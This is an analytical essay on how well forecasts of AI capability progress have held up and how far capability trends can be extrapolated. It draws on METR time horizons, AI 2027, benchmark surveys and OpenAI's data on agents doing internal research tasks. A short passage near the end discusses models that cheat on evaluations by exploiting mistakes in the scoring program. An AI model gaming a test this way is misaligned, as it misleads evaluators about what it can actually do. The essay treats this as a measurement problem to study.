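On the logit scale, forecasters expected about twice as much progress as occurred on SWE-bench Verified and about half as much as occurred on Cybench. Epoch AI looked at their reasons and found that, for Cybench, many had assumed developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, forecasters correctly reasoned that developers were training their models hard for the test, but scores still stalled near 80%. In Epoch AI's own runs, all models combined had solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model could reach a forecast of 88% only by solving some that no model had solved in those runs.

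The RE-Bench forecast may be less accurate than it looks. The result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models released that year might have scored higher.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. Their biggest mistake was on weapons, where they correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat but did not expect models to help people with only basic training very much.

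### Forecasts for 2026

In late 2025 the panel forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

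Reports of this result differ. Todd says that the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If Todd's figure comes from a set of the same size, it means eight correct answers, only three more than the reader reported. With a sample this small, five correct answers are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low on either report, but the exact size of the error is unknown.

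Panelists also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. According to Todd, most expected it to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. His own forecast was six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and it seemed on track in October.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast for when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Those dates look late, because the horizon was three hours in April 2026 and would reach eight hours in about October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven. Models may already have reached eight hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week, which at the usual ratio between the two horizons would mean an 80% horizon of about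 seven to ten hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast a median 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, but she allowed for faster growth. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra had raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

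The outcome will probably fall between her two forecasts. Astra, released in early September, has a time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which is already at the top of her January range. If horizons keep doubling about every 110 days, the best model at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours. This comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since January.

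People also disagree about whether predictions of AI's forecasting ability have come true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that superforecasters were still more accurate than every model. The institute's announcement quotes two predictions of when that would change. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* would mean that Cowen was right, or that even his estimate was slightly too long. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares new models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. People might also do better today, particularly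 if they used the models.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest apparent miss concerns research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in a survey when AI would solve an unsolved problem on par with the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

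Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and Todd thinks this could take several years. If the proof fails, the researchers' forecast could still be right on its strictest reading. On a looser reading, it already looks much too late, because OpenAI claimed in October to have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems. Some of those proofs may also be wrong, but the forecast would hold on this reading only if nearly all the important ones were wrong.

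Other forecasters were closer. In 2025 the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, though a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd himself gave 7% for the end of 2027. He had expected finding something new to be much harder for AI than answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath. When Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

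### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was among the detailed forecasts that predicted the fastest AI progress. It begins in 2025 and describes full automation of coding leading to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's authors (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), compares how long progress on each measure took with how long the scenario allowed. A pace of 100% means that progress is on schedule.

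In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%. In October Todd gave a range of 70 to 90%, citing the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The rise probably reflects some real acceleration, but the estimate also depends on the averaging method. In February, grouping the predictions by type before averaging gave 58 to 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% from the same data. That difference is as large as the change between February and July.

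Progress was slowest on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model got 74.5%. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors now think they overestimated the effect in early 2025. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' model but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The scenario's written descriptions were more accurate. It was about right that in 2025 assistants could order a meal but struggled to win users, and that coding agents were starting to change programmers' work.

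The authors are grading their own predictions, although they have published the full list for others to check. As Todd notes, *AI 2027* described the course of events they thought most likely, but their median dates were later. They should therefore have expected events to lag somewhat behind the scenario.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the same forecasters wrote that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

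### Promises by company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known public predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. It marks four as missed:

- Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
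- In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them.

The one success belongs to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

One success in five is a poor record, but the site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions and relies on AI models to check its verdicts. Some of its grades also measure something other than capability. It counts Hinton as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but hospitals can keep hiring them even if software reads scans better than they do.

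Todd judges the company leaders much more kindly. He thinks a reader would have forecast well by expecting whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. The two assessments disagree less than they seem to, because the ledger counts a prediction as missed even if it comes true soon after its date. A year's delay may matter a great deal to someone planning a budget, but it hardly matters to someone asking whether AI will transform the economy this decade.

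However, Todd's rule only works for promises that somebody can check, such as the share of code that AI will write. Musk's promise of AI "smarter than any human" has no agreed test, so neither he nor his critics could say how late he was.

### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. The evidence is firm only for the public, who gave lower forecasts than the experts on FrontierMath for every date and much later dates on time horizons. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on FrontierMath, and superforecasters gave the earlier date for the eight-hour horizon. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities to the AI results than the experts did, but the two groups were about equally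 accurate across all 38 questions with known answers.

People who follow AI closely and expect fast progress forecast well in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that project staff who agreed to be named ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. They were more accurate than most on hacking and on how little the public would worry about AI. They were least accurate on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

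It is hard to forecast more accurately than a simple trend line. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared people with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. The comparison somewhat favored the rules, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, whereas few people would have predicted AI scores in 2022 by assuming no change.

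The accuracy of forecasts for AI in 2026 depends on which trend the forecaster used. METR's trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 give 50% time horizons of 22, 45 and 124 hours for the end of the year. If the true figure is near 85 hours, the trend since 2019 will have been nearly four times too low and the trend since 2024 about 50% too high. Both were available in January. Cotra's median was only slightly above the slowest trend, and Todd says that his early forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. Choosing a figure between the two was sensible when nobody knew whether the acceleration would last, but that figure was bound to be too low if it did.

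So human forecasters erred more by doubting the recent trend than by ignoring trends altogether. After a surprise, some overcorrected, as with MATH in 2023, the Metaculus group on FrontierMath in early 2025 and perhaps Cotra's March figure. Forecasts were most often too low on hard tests where models had a lot of room to improve, especially in mathematics, and were also too low on AI companies' revenue. They were more often too high when a score was close to its ceiling or when the prediction was about AI taking over whole jobs.

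### How much evidence the misses provide

Forecasts of AI capabilities are not independent, so counting the ones that were too low overstates the evidence that forecasters have a strong bias towards caution. Reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning raised scores in mathematics, programming and hacking at about the same time, so anyone who underestimated these methods made forecasts that were too low on several tests at once.

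A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose there are n errors of similar size, and every pair of them has correlation ρ. Their average then says as much about forecasters' general bias as this many independent errors would:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, the forecasts are only as informative as about 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred such forecasts are barely better. The 0.7 is only an illustration, and the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified shows that not all the errors are in the same direction. But the correlation is probably high, since Ho and colleagues explained most of the variation in benchmark scores with a single number for each model. Asking experts, superforecasters and the public the same question doesn't help much either, because the same surprise makes all three wrong.

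Older forecasts are more informative here than another dozen from 2025 would be. In both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, held before reasoning models existed, forecasters underestimated AI progress. That makes a lasting bias more plausible, though both studies used the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, so they are not fully independent. A cautious reader might count the whole record as three or four tests, with forecasts too low in most of them. This is a reason to raise forecasts of benchmark scores somewhat, but doing so would not guard against errors if progress slowed, since none of these periods included a long slowdown.

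Accuracy on short-range questions hasn't helped to settle the long-range ones either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100.

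## How far ahead can a capability trend be trusted?

A trend in AI capability can be a good guide to the next year but a poor guide to the next five. The curve may flatten, a new method may change its slope, or developers may run short of money, chips or electricity. Companies or governments may halt the work, and the tests may stop measuring the same thing. Some of these changes cause forecast errors that stay about the same size however far ahead the forecaster looks, while others cause errors that compound every year.

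### Why past data cannot fix a ceiling

Few things grow exponentially for ever. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, the same S-shape that test scores follow, but with the date along the horizontal axis. For a time horizon h, the equation is:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the horizon reaches half of it, and r sets the speed of growth. Long before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than the 1 beside it, so dropping the 1 makes almost no difference:

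h(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K × e^(−r·t₀)) × e^(rt)

This is exponential growth at rate r. K and t₀ appear only inside the first bracket, so early data can determine their combination but not either value separately. If the ceiling K were twice as high and t₀ came one doubling time later, the early data would look the same.

The logistic curve is lower than the exponential by the fraction h/K, the horizon divided by its ceiling, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so a 10% shortfall would be too small to detect. A single measurement this noisy would reveal the bend only once the horizon had reached around half its ceiling.

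Suppose the horizon today is five hours and its early doubling time was four months. Here are three curves that fit:

| | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years earlier | 4.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| One year earlier | 39 minutes | 38 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Today | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| One year later | 30 hours | 39 hours | 40 hours |
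| Two years later | 77 hours | 243 hours | 320 hours |
| Five years later | 100 hours | 994 hours | 163,840 hours |

The three histories differ by at most about 5%. The forecasts for next year are also fairly close, but the forecasts for five years ahead range from 100 hours to about 80 years of full-time work.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

METR had set the logistic curve aside because growth showed no sign of slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had counted as the best of their time, the newest from 19 November 2025. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They claimed only that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued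 exponential growth, not that progress was about to stop.

The comparison of errors is biased towards the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. With horizons measured in minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon adds 324 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold adds less than 0.1. The few newest models therefore determined the fit almost entirely, and many curves look alike over so short a period. Ge and colleagues also tested their curve on the same data they used to fit it.

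Later models provide a better test. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the turning point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes on the tasks Ge and colleagues used, so a turning point then implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in their data, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes on those tasks, though with a wide uncertainty interval. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the low end of its interval, about five hours, is above the ceiling.

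Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason. The first reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, so only data from the second half of 2026 can test it. So far the forecast has been much too low. METR's original trend, extended from Opus 4.5, gives a horizon of about 14 hours for September 2026, while GPT-6 Astra's was about a working week. The figures Faisal relays from November also show no plateau, with horizons still doubling every 3.6 months.

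Ge and colleagues' explanation of the trend may still be right. An S-curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, so the product of a fixed set of S-curves also grows at a falling rate. On this view, long exponential growth requires new methods to arrive as the old ones run out, and acceleration requires a new method with a large effect. Extending the trend therefore means predicting that developers will keep finding such methods. Ge and colleagues say that we can't tell from the data whether they will.

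### The break of 2024

Developers did find one, and both METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, on which models work without external tools, showed no acceleration. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

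*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) also credits reasoning models. During 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%, largely without bigger training runs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl infer that there are more such techniques to discover and that further improvement is more likely than a plateau. Ge and colleagues interpret the same rise as a single gain that will run out. One success shows that a new method can speed up progress a lot, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens.

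A forecaster could have foreseen that models would be trained to reason step by step more easily than when it would happen or how much it would help. Researchers had been prompting models to reason this way since 2022, and OpenAI released the first model trained to do so, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Earlier scores didn't indicate how well the training would work.

A break in the trend takes months to show up in the data. If the doubling time falls from 196.5 days, METR's figure since 2019, to 88.6 days, its figure since 2024, the old trend line underestimates the horizon by a factor that doubles every 161 days. The measured horizon of any one model is uncertain by a factor of about two, so a single measurement won't clearly depart from the old line until more than five months after the break. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, false accelerations often appeared, which suggests waiting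 for several measurements.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* appeared in March 2025, six months after o1-preview, and still used a doubling time of about seven months. It projected that AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for two to four more years, or between 2027 and 2029. A seven-month doubling time would take Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon to about six hours by September 2026, but Astra's horizon was more than six times that. The projection was probably too slow, although METR's tasks have changed since, and even odds of completing a week of software work is a standard easier to meet than doing "a wide range" of week-long tasks. METR had also given a much wider range of one to four doublings a year. The actual pace between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Astra was about 3.5 doublings a year, so the wide range was a better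 forecast than the central trend.

Trends found since then have broken too. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that the time horizon of models answering without written reasoning would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

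Sudden advances are common in other technologies. M'Hamdi and Jeong studied 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026). For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they looked for years in which the best products improved by more than about 26%. Of these bursts, 77.8% lasted a single year. They then tried to forecast the next burst for 204 capabilities. Adding twenty market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers, did not improve on forecasts made from past advances alone. Components differ from AI models in many ways, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a smooth long-run average can hide jumps whose timing outsiders can't predict.

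### Was there a second break in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, raised the question of whether progress had sped up again. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own capability index. When others converted its score to Epoch AI's index, it was roughly on trend. As a reader pointed out, both results rest on the same Anthropic data. They probably differ because Anthropic had been behind its rivals, so a model that caught up would look like an acceleration only when compared with Anthropic's earlier models.

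Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large, and a company can't repeat such a jump every few months. He predicted that if the acceleration was real, METR would find an 80% horizon of about six hours. According to Naam, METR's chart shows a horizon of four hours. That is well short of six but about four times the figure for Opus 4.6, so it does little to settle whether the acceleration was real.

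METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, explains that the public models alone are consistent with one upward step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Only the unreleased models make the trend steeper, so a forecaster without access to them could not have known that it had changed.

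The forecast also depends on why the pace has increased. METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The faster pace might last if it comes from AI speeding up research, but faster growth in spending must eventually end.

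### Money, chips, electricity and data

In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing power used to train notable models was doubling about every six months. That means a fourfold increase each year and about a thousandfold increase in five. Historically, the price of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year, according to Todd, but in early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. Here is what the trend would do to the cost of a training run that costs $1 billion today:

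| Years ahead | Computing power | Cost if prices fall 30% a year | Cost if prices stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | $2.8 billion | $4 billion |
| 2 | 16 times | $7.8 billion | $16 billion |
| 5 | 1,024 times | $172 billion | $1,024 billion |

A lack of money looks unlikely to stop the trend within two years. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, faster than the 2.8-fold annual rise in costs that the trend requires if prices keep falling. Funding is less certain over five years, because revenue would have to keep growing nearly threefold every year from a much larger base.

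Chips and electricity depend on factories and power plants that take years to build, so a shortage in the coming year would mostly be visible already. In the best-known study of when these limits will be reached, Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the tightest limit, followed by chips. That is roughly enough to keep computing power on trend until then. In another study that year, Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Both studies came before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Models generate much of their own training material that way, so running out of human text may matter less than it once seemed.

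METR's assessment of Anthropic is more recent but looks only 12 months ahead. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over that period. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. According to thezvi, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

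A shortage of computing power would probably slow the trend without ending it. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability gains 0.55 units each year, of which better methods supply about 0.3. Under their formula, if computing power for training stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time of the horizon would lengthen from about four months to seven and a half. The horizon would be 2.5 times shorter than on the old trend after one year, and about 100 times shorter after five. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need computing power to find and test better methods.

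### Pauses and regulation

A shortage usually develops gradually, but a company or government can suddenly decide to stop training, and past measurements don't reflect that decision. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi expects very fast progress to be possible in 2027, but adds that his dates would be later if companies or governments acted together to limit the pace.

A pause delays the trend by the length of the pause. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month pause makes it 3.2 times shorter on any later date than it would have been without the pause, and a one-year pause makes it ten times shorter. This assumes that work resumes at the old pace. If companies kept buying chips and testing ideas on smaller models during the pause, they might quickly recover part of the lost time.

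A forecaster who thinks a pause is possible would do better to give separate forecasts with and without it, along with its probability, than to average them into a single number. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, she would expect about 400 hours after a year without a pause and about 130 hours after a year with a six-month pause. If she thinks a pause is 20% likely, the average is about 350 hours, which she doesn't expect in either case.

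The chance of a pause also depends on how fast capabilities improve. The researcher Paul Christiano, whose forecasts thezvi reports, expects very rapid progress very soon and therefore calls for a pause. If faster progress makes pauses more likely, political decisions are most likely to invalidate the steepest forecasts. However, a call for restraint is only weak evidence that a pause will happen. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the industry to slow down before METR reported that his company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

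The November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues cover public models, so if a law delayed releases but allowed training to continue, the published trend would flatten while the best unreleased models kept improving.

### How little the public record can support

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data could not support such a forecast. He assembled 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 with openly published weights, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. To forecast capability from computing power, an analyst needs figures for both from the same system. Costa found estimates of training computing power for 43 systems and METR time horizons, as a measure of capability, for 26, but only seven systems had both. None of the open systems had a time horizon, and none of the closed systems released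 in 2026 had a computing estimate.

Seven systems are too few to show whether computing power, better methods or something else caused the gains. Companies also disclosed less about their newest closed models, which matter most for a forecast, so the missing data aren't random.

Costa also counted the sources of the 71 quantitative results in his sample and found that 52 of them, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the collection was as diverse as one with 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results probably share the error. Costa chose the systems partly to suit his planned analysis, so the 73% describes his sample, not the whole field. But forecasters do rely heavily on METR, and few other groups have measured the same thing for long enough to check METR's results.

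Changing the tasks can change the trend. For seven systems that METR measured on both its original tasks and the larger set from January 2026, Costa found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, a forecast of five doublings that was correct on the old tasks would look too low by a factor of two on the new ones, where evaluators would measure about six. Detecting a difference of 10% between the scales with reasonable confidence would take about 31 systems measured on both sets. METR has since changed its tasks again.

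### Ceilings, test software and cheating

A test measures a model well only if the model fails some of it. When METR doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the upper bound for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or a statistical artefact.

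Longer tasks fix this for a time, but they require more and more human work. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, the length of the tasks and the hours people spend on them must also grow about tenfold. Evaluators can estimate the human times instead, as METR did for most of its longest tasks in January, but then part of the trend depends on guesses.

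Newsroom America says the main question about METR's results is how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work. The gap in performance may already be large, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at only 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

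The software that runs a test also affects the result. When METR (2026) moved the same tasks to a different evaluation program, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes were within the confidence intervals, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. Results can also depend on how many attempts, which tools and how much computing power evaluators allow. Costa therefore argues that a forecast should specify these conditions along with the benchmark.

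Evaluators must also decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats, such as by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at ten-hour tasks, with four honest successes, two cheats and four failures. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if they are left out and 60% if they count as successes. With the typical slope of METR's curves, the same behaviour therefore gives a 50% horizon of about 6, 10 or 16 hours, respectively. The highest is more than two and a half times the lowest, a difference equal to over four months of progress at the current pace.

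### One, two and five years ahead

If the horizon is 40 hours now and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 400 hours after one year, 4,100 after two and 4.2 million after five. The table shows the factor by which those forecasts would be wrong if one thing changed:

| Change | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curve has a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 1.4 | 5 | 4,200 |
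| The doubling time goes back to seven months | 3.1 | 9.4 | 270 |
| Computing power for training stops growing | 2.5 | 6.3 | 100 |
| Developers pause for six months | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| New tasks stretch the scale by a fifth | 1.6 | 2.5 | 10 |

For forecasts one year ahead, every error in the table is at most about a factor of three, which is about six months of progress. That is too imprecise to predict an exact level, but a forecaster can still say roughly what kind of task models will be able to do. She should start from the recent trend and allow for a factor of three in either direction.

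Another break like the one in 2024 would cause the largest error in a one-year forecast, and the table does not account for it. If the doubling time halved again, the forecast would be ten times too low after one year and a hundred times too low after two. METR's record covers about seven years and contains one clear break of that size. If we assume a one-in-seven chance each year, the probability of avoiding another break is about 86% over one year, 73% over two and 46% over five. This rate is little more than a guess because it is based on a single event, and AI-accelerated research could make breaks more frequent.

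The size of the error in a two-year forecast depends mostly on whether progress stays steady, slows, pauses or is changed by a new method. A single interval around one trend line therefore makes the forecast look more certain than it is. It is more useful to forecast each case separately and give each a probability. A shortage of inputs could slow progress within two years, but is still fairly unlikely to stop it.

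The five-year figure of 4.2 million hours is about 2,000 years of one person's full-time work. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so no evaluator could check whether the forecast had come true.

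## How much real work can AI do when its test scores rise?

AI companies can check benchmark trends against the work their own staff give to models. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its coding agents, which write programs, run them and act on the results. Between March and October, the share of research tasks they completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Despite these large gains, the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while on METR's tasks GPT-6 Astra has an even chance of completing work that would take a person about 40 hours.

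### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The kind of work mattered more than its length:

| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing inference code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Programming is one of the fields where benchmark scores have risen fastest, so ranking these jobs by test scores might have put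 them in nearly the reverse order. Writing new inference code is probably harder for agents partly because the code has to work with a large existing system, whereas monitoring a run mostly means noticing when something looks wrong.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). This effect could be large. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on everything else, but monitoring grew from none of the delegated work to 39% of it, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%.

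The mix of tasks did change. In its September report, OpenAI found that agents' output between January and August had grown notably in technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates in the table. But researchers were also handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Benchmark tasks stay the same, so the better scores must come from the models or the software around them.

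For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the data favour work that is easy to check. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An agent that fails on its own may therefore still be useful to someone who steers it.

### Finding the context

Most benchmarks, including METR's, use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people. The goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

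OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, is closer to ordinary work. Experts compare a model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. Models did best when the prompt contained everything they needed. They seemed to do worse in occupations where people have to build relationships over time or work out what a client really wants.

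In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test in which models must find the context themselves. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the model joins a mock private-equity deal and must search about 2,000 files for the facts. The best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Missing context probably explains only part of the low scores, since the tasks are also very long and some models' safety filters lowered their results in biology and cybersecurity.

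AI agents also score low on other tests of realistic work. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a benchmark to check predictions that AI would soon surpass people in almost all jobs, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about a quarter of its assignments. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, but that result predates every model released in 2026.

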